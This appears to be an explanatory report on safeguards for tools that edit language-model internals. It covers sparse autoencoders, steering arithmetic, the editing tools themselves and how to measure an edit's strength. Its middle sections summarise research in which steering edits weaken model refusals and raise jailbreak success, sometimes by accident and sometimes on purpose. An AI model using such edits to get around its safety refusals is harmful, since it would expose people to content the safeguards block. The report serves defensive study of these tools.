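# Safeguards for tools that edit the internals of AI models: access, confirmation, audit logs and emergency shut-off

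## What does it mean to edit a model's internals, and which tools allow it?

A large language model turns the words it receives into numbers, passes the numbers through many processing stages called layers, and uses the result to produce the next piece of text. Most people can influence this calculation only by changing what they type. Since 2024, a few companies and research groups have offered tools that change the calculation directly. A user picks a concept that the model represents internally and adjusts it with a slider or a few lines of code, which changes the model's answers. Interpretability researchers use these tools to test their explanations of how models work, and developers can use them to adjust a model's behaviour without retraining it.

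The same controls also work on more worrying concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) catalogued the internal concepts of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and found some related to deception, bias and dangerous or criminal content. They also report that edits could get around the model's safeguards, which is the reason to ask what safeguards the editing tools themselves need.

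Four safeguards are often proposed. Access limits restrict who may make which edits. Confirmation requires a user to approve a strong or risky edit before it takes effect. An audit log is a protected record of who edited which model, when and with what result. A global off switch disables all edits on a service at once. Access limits are already a documented practice for tools of this kind, while the arguments for the other three rely more on experience in other fields and on design reasoning.

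In this report, an edit means any change someone makes to a model's internal activations or weights to alter its behaviour.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an adjustment to the vector, based partly on the earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again.

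The numbers in the residual stream are activations, which exist only while the model runs and differ with every input. The weights are the stored parameters that determine what each layer does with its input, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Because each layer adds to what it received, an edit to the residual stream at a middle layer carries through to every later layer and can alter the output.

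A single number in the residual stream usually means little. Templeton and colleagues worked from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions, which are patterns spread across many of the numbers. The further a token's vector extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Under a second hypothesis, superposition, a model could hold more concepts than its vectors have numbers, because the directions need only be nearly perpendicular and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many of these. A direction is called a feature when it tends to correspond to a concept that a person can name.

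Finding the directions is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. It has two stages. The first, the encoder, takes the activation vector x and calculates a value for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a list of numbers that the SAE has learned for that feature, b_i is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The second stage, the decoder, approximates the original vector x by multiplying each feature's direction by its value and adding the results. Training penalises the squared difference between x and this approximation, and the total size of the feature values. The first penalty makes the approximation more accurate, while the second pushes most feature values to zero, so the SAE learns to represent each token with a few features from a very large set.

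Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

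An SAE learns features without being given a list of concepts, so the features have no names at first. In 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the company collected passages that activated each feature, both strongly and weakly, asked Claude what they had in common, and used the answer as the label. Such a label describes when a feature activates, but Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) warns that this does not reliably predict what happens when someone turns the feature up.

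Researchers can test what a feature does by changing its value and observing the model's output. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on typing errors in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues set it to three times its highest observed value while the model processed correct code, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. When they set it to a strongly negative value on code that did have a bug, the model gave the output that the correct code would have produced. These results are much better evidence than a label, because they show that the feature affects the model's calculation.

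How far features can be trusted is less settled than early results suggested. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay survey from September 2026, recounts how confidence fell over 2024 and 2025: different teams that mapped the same model got different features, and features that had seemed to have a clear meaning also activated on loosely related or unrelated text. There is also a newer dispute about whether SAE features are the right units to study. Templeton and colleagues had found individual neurons clearly harder to interpret than SAE features. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that most neurons in large modern models already stand for one central concept, citing a figure of roughly 90% from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, judges this a meaningful result that its admirers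 have somewhat oversold. If Cammarata is right, future tools may let users edit neurons instead of SAE features. The safeguards would face much the same problem, since the label on a neuron's slider may also be wrong.

### The arithmetic of an edit

An activation edit, or steering, changes the activations while the model runs. In its simplest form it is one addition:

x' = x + αv

Here x is the activation vector at some layer, v is the steering vector (the direction of the concept), α is the strength, and x' is what the next layer receives. In a toy model with three numbers per token, if x is (2, 1, −1), v is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α is 5, then x' is (2, 4, 3). A negative α moves x in the opposite direction. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the sum is the same, and the software repeats it at each token chosen for the edit. In the experiments Anthropic published in October 2024, the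 edit covered the whole prompt, including the user's question. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, because steering the question may change how the model interprets it.

A researcher can get the vector v from an SAE or by comparing the model's activations on contrasting pairs of texts, and the formula is the same either way.

With an SAE there is a second way to write the edit, in which the user sets a feature's value directly. Goodfire's account gives the steps. The SAE encodes x into a list of feature values h, and decodes h into an approximation of x. Some part of x is always missing from the approximation; call it the error, ε, so that

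x = decode(h) + ε

The user changes one or more of the values, which turns h into h̃. The tool decodes the new list and adds the old error back:

x̃ = decode(h̃) + ε

The model then runs its remaining layers on x̃. Restoring ε preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture. Without it, the output could change even if the user had edited nothing.

The two forms are closely related. The decoder only multiplies and adds, so if the user changes just feature i, the difference between x̃ and x is (h̃_i − h_i) times that feature's direction. This is x + αv again, with α equal to the feature's new value minus its old one. If the user sets a feature to 8, the edit adds 8 times the direction at a token where the feature was 0, and 2 times the direction at a token where it was 6. Adding a constant multiple of the direction would change both tokens by the same amount.

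Tools differ in how far they let users change a feature's value. Goodfire's preview kept every setting between the highest value observed for the feature and the negative of that value. (An SAE never produces negative values by itself, but setting a negative value blocks the feature.) Templeton and colleagues set their best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Goodfire found that turning one feature up usually worked, but suppressing a behaviour often required changing several features at once, perhaps because SAEs tend to learn near-duplicates and because later layers may restore what a single edit removed.

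Besides addition, Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the documentation of a public website for browsing and editing features, lists two other methods. The first splits the activation vector into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, then multiplies only the part along v by the strength. The second is a cap, which intervenes only when the activations would pass a set point along v, and is used as a safety measure, to keep a model in its assistant role. The meaning of "strength" therefore depends on the method. A strength of zero makes no edit under addition, but it erases the direction altogether under multiplication, where a strength of one makes no edit. Designers of a reset button or an off switch need to know this, because setting every slider to zero would not always return the model to normal.

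### Activation edits and weight edits

An activation edit doesn't change the stored weights, so once the software stops applying it, new conversations run as they did before. The edit can still affect a conversation already under way, because the model continues to read the text it wrote under the edit. Many systems also store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, and those results carry the edit until the system discards or recomputes them.

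A weight edit changes the model's stored parameters. The most familiar kind is fine-tuning, which means further training on extra data. The change is stored in the model file and every copy of it, so it persists without extra software until someone restores the earlier version. To do that, someone must have kept the earlier version and know which copies to replace. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be nobody who can do this.

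In 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. *Golden Gate Claude* distinguishes this edit from a system prompt, which only adds text before the user's, and from fine-tuning, which in its words would "create a new black box". A system prompt is not an edit in the sense used here, because it changes neither the weights nor the method of calculation.

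An activation edit is different from a weight edit but can easily become one. A constant added to a layer's activations can be stored in the model's parameters as a fixed offset, which makes it a weight edit even though the computation is the same. An activation edit can also last indefinitely if a program reapplies it with every request. So it is not safe to assume that an activation edit is temporary just because it is reversible.

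### The tools and their present state

Golden Gate Claude was barely an editing tool for visitors to Anthropic's website, because Anthropic had already chosen which feature to change and by how much. Visitors clicked a bridge logo and chatted with the edited model. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration ran for 24 hours in May 2024.

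Anthropic later ran a small trial in which outsiders could make edits themselves. According to the request form for its Beta Steering API (an interface that lets one program call another), selected developers would get access to a subset of Claude's internal features, with documentation and example code, for experiments only. The form gives no end date, and Anthropic reserved the right to change or discontinue the service at any time. The API is more a part of these tools' history than a current option.

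Goodfire's preview, released in September 2024, gave users more control. It was a chat window connected to Llama-3-8B, with an SAE at layer 19. For a given reply, the software calculated and displayed the features that had contributed most to the next token. Users could turn these features up or down and see how the reply changed. Before release, Goodfire removed a significant portion of the features it judged harmful.

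Goodfire's second product, Ember, which Contrary Research says launched in December 2024, put the same idea into an API for developers. The functions in its *Quickstart*, written for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, went well beyond sliders. A developer could search for features by meaning, or compare two sets of texts to find the features that distinguished them. A function called Auto Steer took a plain-language description and chose both the features and their settings. Edits could also depend on which other features were active. In the guide's example, features for jokes are turned up whenever the features for talking like a pirate are active. Users could also set a rule that aborted the reply if a chosen feature rose past a threshold. This rule is the closest of these tools' documented functions to an automatic shut-off, but the user had to set it, and it stopped only that user's own text.

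Ember also shows how an activation edit can persist. A developer could save a set of edits as a small text file and send its contents with each request, which still named the unedited model. To undo the edits, the developer left the file's contents out of the request.

Neither product is still offered in that form. According to a February 2026 notice on Goodfire's page, the SAE demo interface and the API "have been deprecated". Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents the company's current product, Silico, as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Users examine a model's internals to find the cause of a failure, and may then change the training data, the training objective or the architecture. Those changes end up in the weights. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's technology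 chief, gives the enterprise price as $1,000 per seat per month, with special pricing and grants for safety researchers to follow. According to the analyst firm Verdantix, individual researchers can download Silico for macOS and companies can run it on their own infrastructure.

With Ember, every edit passed through Goodfire's servers, where the company could in principle filter it, log it or switch it off. When a customer runs the software on its own machines and the result is a new set of weights, Goodfire has no such control unless it builds it into the product or the contract.

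Neuronpedia still offers the older kind of tool to the public. On its steering page, a user chooses a model, searches for features by their explanations and sets the strength of each with a slider. The page shows replies from the default and steered models side by side. A reset button restarts the session, a share button saves the chat under a link, and a fixed random seed lets someone else reproduce the output. Programs can do all this through an API, at up to 240 requests an hour. In the documentation's example, the strength is 38.5 and a separate setting multiplies it by 4, so the tool adds 154 times the stored vector. Whether that is a large edit depends on the size of the original activations, which the slider does not show.

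Signed-in users can also upload their own vectors to Neuronpedia. It treats each one like any other feature, with a dashboard and a default strength, under whatever label the user typed. If a tool's main protection is a filtered list of features, that protection doesn't cover uploaded vectors.

The last pair of tools gives the most freedom and is for people who write code. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that researchers can download very large open-weight models but often lack the machines to run them, so most interpretability work concerns models far behind the best. NNsight is an open-source programming library in which a researcher writes an experiment as ordinary code, for example "take the output of this layer, add this vector, save what comes out at the end". Instead of running the code line by line, the library first turns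 the whole experiment into a graph of operations, a compact description that can also be stored. The researcher can run that graph on a local machine or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, loaded across many processors. NDIF inserts the researcher's operations into the model's own calculation and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

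NNsight gives users access to a model's activations, gradients (the quantities that training uses to decide how to change a model) and parameters, rather than sliders or a list of approved features. The same few lines of code can therefore read a model, steer it or prepare a change to its weights. On NDIF, several researchers share one loaded copy of a model, so each person's edits must stay within their own run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list support for safe sharing among the service's features. Activation edits suit this arrangement well because they can apply to a single request and end with it. A change to the shared weights that outlasted its request would alter every other researcher's results, quite possibly without any of them noticing.

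## What can go wrong when a model's internals are edited?

Companies train their language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. Most of the evidence on the dangers of editing concerns these refusals, because they are easy to measure. Researchers send a model the same list of harmful requests before and after an edit, and each time calculate the share it answers, called the harmful compliance rate.

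An edit can cause harm in three ways. A user may strengthen a concept for an ordinary purpose and not notice that the model has also become more likely to answer harmful requests. Someone with bad intentions may edit the model to get that result. And a developer may edit a model to improve a product and then release it to the public, making the product easier to misuse even for people with no access to the editing tool.

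*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) shows that activation edits disable a model's refusals far more reliably when the editor intends this than when it happens by accident. Limits on who may edit, and records of what they did, are meant for such deliberate misuse. They help much less with the other two harms, where the person making the edit has permission and means well.

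### Side effects that the user does not notice

*The Rogue Scalpel* is also the main study of accidental harm. Korznikov and colleagues examined what happens to a model's refusals when an edit isn't meant to affect them. The paper appeared in September 2025, and a revision in February 2026 changed many of the numbers.

The test requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful prompts in ten categories, including fraud, malware, harassment and privacy. Before editing, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, complied with none of them. The researchers then tried 1,000 edits with random directions, which are lists of randomly drawn numbers that don't represent any concept, and another 1,000 with features from an SAE that Goodfire had trained on layer 19 of the same model. For every edit, they sent the model all 100 prompts, and a second language model, Qwen3-8B, marked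 each answer safe or unsafe.

To compare edits across models and layers, they set the strength in proportion to the activations:

α = c · μ

Here μ is the average length of the activation vectors at the chosen layer, and c is the relative strength. At c = 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation vector. The random directions on Llama 3.1 8B had a relative strength of 0.75.

Random directions and SAE features produced the same average harmful compliance rate, 4.6%, so an edit made the model answer, on average, four or five of the 100 harmful prompts it had refused. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made it answer at least one of these prompts, and none made it answer more than 35. A feature that made the model answer a harmful prompt in one category was usually only slightly more likely than other features to do so in another.

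This means that testing features in advance takes a lot of computation. Checking 1,000 features against 100 prompts takes 100,000 answers, and that covers only one layer and one edit strength in one small model. A feature that passes may still fail on a new prompt. Both problems affect any tool that relies on a list of approved features.

In the revised paper, the text gives 353 features that broke five or more refusals, but a figure caption gives 668. The caption is probably left over from the first version, which also gives 668. The worst feature broke 49 refusals in that version and 35 in the revised one. The lower count also fits better with the results for random directions, 387 of which broke five or more.

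Rates were all higher in the first version. Random directions averaged 17% on Llama 3 8B and 10% on Qwen2.5 7B, and SAE features averaged 11% on Llama 3.1 8B. But the random edits in that version were also stronger, with c at 1.5 or 2, and were applied at an earlier layer, so the drop doesn't show that the first measurements were wrong. The rate depends heavily on the settings, and no single percentage describes the risk of steering in general.

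The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* also claimed that SAE features were more dangerous than random directions. That would be important if true, because it would mean that meaningful edits have worse side effects than meaningless ones, but the evidence is weak. On a single harmful prompt, with the same model, layer and strength, features had a compliance rate 2 to 4 points higher. With 1,000 edits of each type and rates of a few per cent, chance could account for about a point of that. A feature that breaks one refusal also seldom breaks the next, so a result on one prompt is a poor guide to the other 99. There was no gap on the full set of prompts, though that comparison isn't clean either, because the random directions were added at the middle layer and the features at layer 19. The abstract listed for the ICLR 2026 conference now describes the two as comparable, which is the most the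 data support.

Even if turning up a feature with a harmless label is only about as risky as adding random noise, that is worrying, because users can't predict this side effect from the label.

In the paper's case study, Korznikov and colleagues took one of the most damaging features, which Goodfire had labelled "brand identity", and applied it at the default strength through Goodfire's public API, which was still open at the time. A company might well turn up such a feature to give its marketing copy a consistent style. With the feature turned up, the model answered several harmful requests, sometimes after a disclaimer and sometimes by presenting the material as fiction. The paper prints only a handful of these replies and gives no success rate for the API, so the case shows that the failure can occur on a public service at ordinary settings, but not how often. A user who wanted marketing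 copy would probably never have discovered the problem, because requests for marketing copy don't normally lead to refusals.

All these counts depend on an automated judge. The researchers had human annotators check 100 answers that the judge had marked unsafe, one for each prompt, and the annotators disagreed with six of the verdicts. If the same error rate held for the main experiment, the 4.6% rate would fall to about 4.3%. However, the researchers did not check for harmful answers that the judge had marked safe, and the judge was instructed to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe whatever it contained. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

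### A developer's edit that weakens a product

When a developer builds an edit into a product, every user gets the edited model, including those looking for a weak spot. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Steering Externalities*. The attackers in their experiments could only type prompts and could not see or change the edit.

The researchers chose two edits that a developer might want. A compliance edit, which they derived entirely from harmless instructions, was meant to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. A JSON edit made the model more likely to answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. They applied each edit to three open-weight chat models and sent the models the 400 harmful prompts of HarmBench, another public test set, without disguising the requests. They also tested whether the edits worked as intended, using 100 harmless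 requests and 100 formatting tasks.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance rate, no edit | 0% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Harmful compliance rate, JSON edit | 11.5% | 20% | 15.5% |
| Harmful compliance rate, compliance edit | 16% | 38.5% | 25.5% |
| Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance edit | 9% → 6% | 2% → 0% | 18% → 1% |
| Valid JSON, before and after JSON edit | 61% → 74% | 63% → 69% | 69% → 81% |

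The compliance edit did more harm than good on Llama 3 8B. The unedited model refused only 2 of the 100 harmless requests, so there was little to improve, and the edit raised the harmful compliance rate by 36.5 points. On Gemma 7B the edit was also risky, but it had a meaningful benefit. A developer who tested only the intended effect would have seen an improvement on all three models and would presumably have released the edit.

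It isn't very surprising that an edit meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests also affects how the model responds to harmful ones. The JSON result matters more for designing safeguards, because few reviewers would see output format as a safety issue.

Xiong and colleagues then added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They used an automated program that keeps rewriting a request until the model answers. Even without an edit, this program succeeded on 71% to 77% of the HarmBench prompts, so these models' refusals were weak to begin with. The JSON edit raised its success rate to between 80% and 90%, and the compliance edit raised it to between 81% and 94%. The paper's introduction mentions a rate of nearly 99%, which is higher than any in its main results. On Llama 2 7B, the compliance edit also raised the success rates of two other attack programs,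 from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. Those tests used only 50 prompts, so the first increase amounts to five more answers.

An edit can be further still from the subject of refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, studied steering vectors for character traits, such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They chose traits with no explicit connection to refusing. To make such a vector, a researcher collects multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and another shows its opposite. The model processes each question once with each answer, and the vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations:

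v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ is the activation at the answer that shows the trait, and h₋ is the activation at the opposite answer. Li and colleagues applied these vectors at several positive and negative strengths to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then tested the models on the 100 prompts of JailbreakBench, both plain and with two simple jailbreak templates that other researchers had published.

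With the plain prompts, steering usually changed the harmful compliance rate by less than 15 points. With a template, steering toward some traits raised it by more than 30 points. The largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models more compliant, as one might guess. More surprisingly, vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposition to LGBTQ rights made models safer.

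In their most dramatic example, Li and colleagues report that steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised its harmful compliance rate from 4% to 42% without any attack, and to 80% when combined with a simple attack. The average change on the same model with plain prompts, across all traits and steering strengths, was 3.3 points. A developer who picks a trait vector without testing it will probably get a small change in safety, in either direction, and occasionally a very large one.

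### Why an unrelated edit can affect refusals

A simplified model helps to explain these results. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activations extend far enough along some direction w, so that the score w · x is above a threshold. An activation edit replaces x with x + αv, which changes the score to

w · x + α(w · v)

The score stays the same only if v is exactly perpendicular to w. The toy activations from the previous section were x = (2, 1, −1). With v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), α = 5, w = (0.6, −0.8, 0) and a threshold of zero, the score before the edit is 0.4, so the model refuses. Although nobody chose v to affect refusals, the edit adds 5 × (−0.48) = −2.4 to the score, which lowers it to −2, and the model answers.

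Xiong and colleagues add an explanation based on how a reply begins. They compared the probabilities that the edited and unedited models gave to each token, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the reply, where a model normally begins with an apology or starts to answer. The differences were especially large for harmful prompts. Every later token depends on the text so far, so a reply that starts as an answer tends to continue as one, and a small change in the early probabilities can decide the whole reply. They also report that about 60% of harmful prompts moved into the region where the model represents harmless ones. This is weaker evidence because it comes from a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps distort distances.

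Li and colleagues estimated each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Then they measured how closely each trait vector aligned with that direction. On five of the six models, under one of the jailbreak templates, vectors that pointed towards refusal lowered harmful compliance and those that pointed away raised it, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no relation. The published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact correlations shouldn't carry much weight.

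Overlap with the refusal direction does not seem to be the whole cause. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part of a vector, the average effect on harmful compliance fell by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that the model's later layers restore the removed part.

Korznikov and colleagues found even less of a connection for SAE features. They compared the 30 most damaging features with the refusal direction on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average was 0.027, not much more than for two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. Both papers can be right because they studied different kinds of vectors. A tool that screened edits by their overlap with the refusal direction would catch some trait vectors but miss the most damaging SAE features.

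Li and colleagues think larger models are more sensitive, but their own averages are mixed. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average change under one template rose from 1.4 points at 3 billion parameters to 20.6 at 14 billion, then fell to 12.7 at 32 billion. With plain prompts it was between 2 and 4 points at every size. The largest model that Korznikov and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, and most of the models in all three papers came out in 2023 or 2024. None of the experiments covers a leading commercial model or measures how many of the harmful answers a separate output filter would have stopped. Automated judges also did the marking in the other two papers. It would be unsafe to apply these percentages to a current product or to assume that a larger model is immune.

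### The cost of strengthening refusals

Since edits can weaken refusals, a developer might hope to strengthen them with a protective edit, one that is itself a safety measure. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained an SAE on the model's sixth layer and looked for features that were active while the model was refusing a request. They then held the feature that worked best in tests at a fixed high value, either 10 or 12.

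| | No edit | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of attacks spread over a conversation | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

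The edit worked as a safety measure, but it also made the model close to useless. At the higher setting, the model refused two thirds of harmless prompts, and on the four-option knowledge test it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the harmless prompts were written to look suspicious, which may explain some of the refusals but not the loss on ordinary tests.

The test scores fell because the model gave more wrong answers, and on the knowledge test it chose option C far too often. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals to answer and found none. To find out whether the feature's link to safety caused the losses, they turned up an unrelated feature, for Western philosophy, and saw losses that were sometimes larger. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the damage seems to come from holding a single feature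 at a high value all the time, whatever the feature is for. They tested only one small model with a fairly small SAE, and a finer set of features might do less harm.

Li and colleagues saw a milder form of the same trade-off with their trait vectors. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse harmful prompts more often, but it also made them refuse harmless ones much more often. With the self-awareness vector, models refused fewer harmless prompts, but their refusals of harmful ones weakened too. A developer who checked only how models handled harmful prompts, or only harmless ones, could mistake one of these vectors for an improvement.

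To reduce these side effects, O'Brien and colleagues suggest applying the refusal edit only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe, which would leave ordinary requests unaffected. Xiong and colleagues made a version of their compliance edit from a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, and in preliminary tests it weakened refusals less and kept the benefit. They more firmly recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch, by testing the model with and without it before release and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. Given the results on Phi-3 Mini, those tests need to include ordinary knowledge and arithmetic, even when the edit is meant to improve safety.

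## How can a tool tell that an edit is strong or risky?

A tool that limits certain edits or asks users to confirm them must identify those edits before they take effect. Strength is the obvious thing to measure, because software can calculate it almost instantly. Risk is harder to measure because it depends on how the edited model will answer future requests. Very strong edits nearly always spoil a model's answers. Moderate edits can weaken a model's refusals while its ordinary answers still look fine, so a tool that measures only strength will miss them.

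### Raw coefficients

The simplest measure of an edit's strength is the number on the slider, the α in x + αv, but it means little without context. In miLLM, a program for running and steering language models, users can enter any value from −300 to 300. According to its documentation, *Feature Steering*, values from 5 to 50 have a moderate effect, and values beyond 100 in either direction frequently cause repetitive or incoherent text. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the model wrote gibberish beyond 0.4. A limit of 20 would allow edits at fifty times that threshold, yet it would block ordinary use of miLLM.

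Part of the difference comes from the length of the vector, since doubling every number in v and halving α gives exactly the same edit. Another part comes from where the vector is added. The personality experiment added a vector at every layer, so the additions could build up, while miLLM adds its vector at the layer its SAE was trained on.

An edit's strength also depends on the size of the activations it changes. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an open-weight model, reports that typical activations in Llama 3.1 8B had a length roughly equal to the layer's number, so about 3 at layer 3 and about 15 at layer 15. If v has length 1, a coefficient of 8 adds nearly three times the typical activation at layer 3, about half of it at layer 15 and about a quarter at layer 30. A user who moves an edit to a different layer without changing the slider can therefore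 make it ten times stronger or weaker.

### Multiples of the highest observed value

Goodfire's preview limited each feature to a range between plus and minus that feature's highest observed value. A user could raise a feature only to the level it had reached in the unedited model, which is a sensible basis for a limit.

However, the highest value depends on the sample of text, and a feature for a rare concept may never have come near its real maximum. Features also differ in scale. At a layer where typical activations have length 15, raising an inactive feature to its highest value adds a fifth of that length if the highest value is 3, and twice that length if it is 30. Goodfire also noticed that some features reliably changed the output while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The company guessed that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an edit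 at one layer changes only part of them.

Multiples of a feature's highest value don't carry over between models either. Claude 3 Sonnet still wrote coherent text with its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times the maximum. The Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B had a highest observed value of 4.77, and settings above 20, about four times that, almost always produced gibberish. Its best setting was around twice the maximum, which Goodfire's rule would not have allowed.

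### Relative strength

Relative strength, c, is the length of the added vector, v, divided by the average length of the activations at that layer, so it accounts for differences in scale. If v is at right angles to an activation of average length, which is nearly true when their directions are unrelated, the edit turns the activation by arctan(c) and multiplies its length by √(1 + c²).

| Relative strength c | Angle turned | Length after the edit | Original part after rescaling |
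|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 | 0.45 |

The last column matters because transformer layers usually rescale activations to a standard length before using them, so a larger edit leaves less of the original activation. At c = 0.5 the original keeps 89% of its size, and at c = 2 it keeps less than half. These figures assume that v is at right angles to the activation. A vector in the same direction lengthens the activation without turning it, and one in the opposite direction cancels it completely at c = 1.

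A tool should leave special tokens out of the average or use the median, because a few very large activations can make an edit look weaker than it is. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) notes that special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of a text, often have very large activations. Suppose 99 ordinary tokens have activations of length 15 and one special token has an activation of length 1,500. The average is about 30, so an edit of size 15 appears to have a relative strength of 0.5, although its relative strength is 1.0 on every ordinary token.

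A better solution is to measure the relative change in the activation at each token, ‖x̃ − x‖ / ‖x‖, where x and x̃ are the activations before and after the edit and the double bars mean the length of a vector. This also works for edits that set a feature to a fixed value, or multiply or cap a direction, where the slider doesn't show how much the edit changes the activation.

Several edits can each stay within a per-feature limit and still add up to a strong edit. Two edits with a relative strength of 0.5 combine to √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 if their directions are at right angles, and to 1.0 if they are parallel. Ten such edits combine to 1.6 at right angles or 5.0 in parallel. The parallel case is realistic because a user who searches for a concept may well find several near-duplicate features. miLLM already adds all the chosen features into a single vector before applying it, so a tool built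 this way could check that vector's length with one more line of code. When edits apply at several layers, the tool can compare the edited and unedited activations after the last edited layer.

### Change in the output

Even when c is measured well, edits with the same c can have very different effects. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) calculated how strongly a model's behaviour responds to small changes in a steering vector, depending on the direction of the change. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the most sensitive direction was 50 to 3,727 times as sensitive as the least sensitive. Those ratios compare extremes, so two directions picked at random would differ much less.

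The sensitive directions made up only 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared length. Removing them reduced the vector's sensitivity by a median factor of 4, and by up to 12, but barely changed its size. A vector with a relative strength of 0.50 would still have about 0.49 afterwards, so a tool that measured only relative strength would treat the two versions as the same edit. The calculation took about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor, which is too slow to repeat whenever a user moves a slider but reasonable as a check when someone uploads a vector.

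A tool can avoid the problem by measuring what happens at the other end of the model, in the probabilities of the next token. One common measure is cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next in a sample of real text. It rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary writing. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how it should change in a simplified model. For small edits, the increase is

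ΔCE ≈ ½ V α²

V measures how unevenly the edit favours different tokens. If an edit raised every token's score equally, V would be zero and the probabilities would stay the same. The formula has no linear term in α because the simplified model already predicts its training text as well as possible, so an edit in either direction can only make its predictions worse. If an edit worsens predictions by 0.02 at strength 1, it worsens them by about 0.08 at strength 2 and 0.32 at strength 4, as long as the approximation holds.

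For very large edits, the increase levels off. The added vector outweighs everything else once the layers rescale it, so the model predicts the same few tokens whatever the user typed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven language models on a million tokens of web text and found both a U-shape around zero and a plateau at the extremes.

Their results suggest a way to set limits. A developer first finds the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. That strength would be a natural hard limit. Below it, the developer looks for the setting that expresses the concept best without raising cross-entropy above a chosen threshold, which would be a natural soft limit. Both limits come from measurements on the model being edited, so the developer doesn't have to borrow numbers from another tool.

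Cross-entropy has drawbacks as a measure of risk. It doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones; an edit meant to make a model talk like a pirate, for example, should change its output a great deal. It is also an average over ordinary text, so a change confined to the first words of replies to harmful requests would hardly affect it.

### What happens as strength rises

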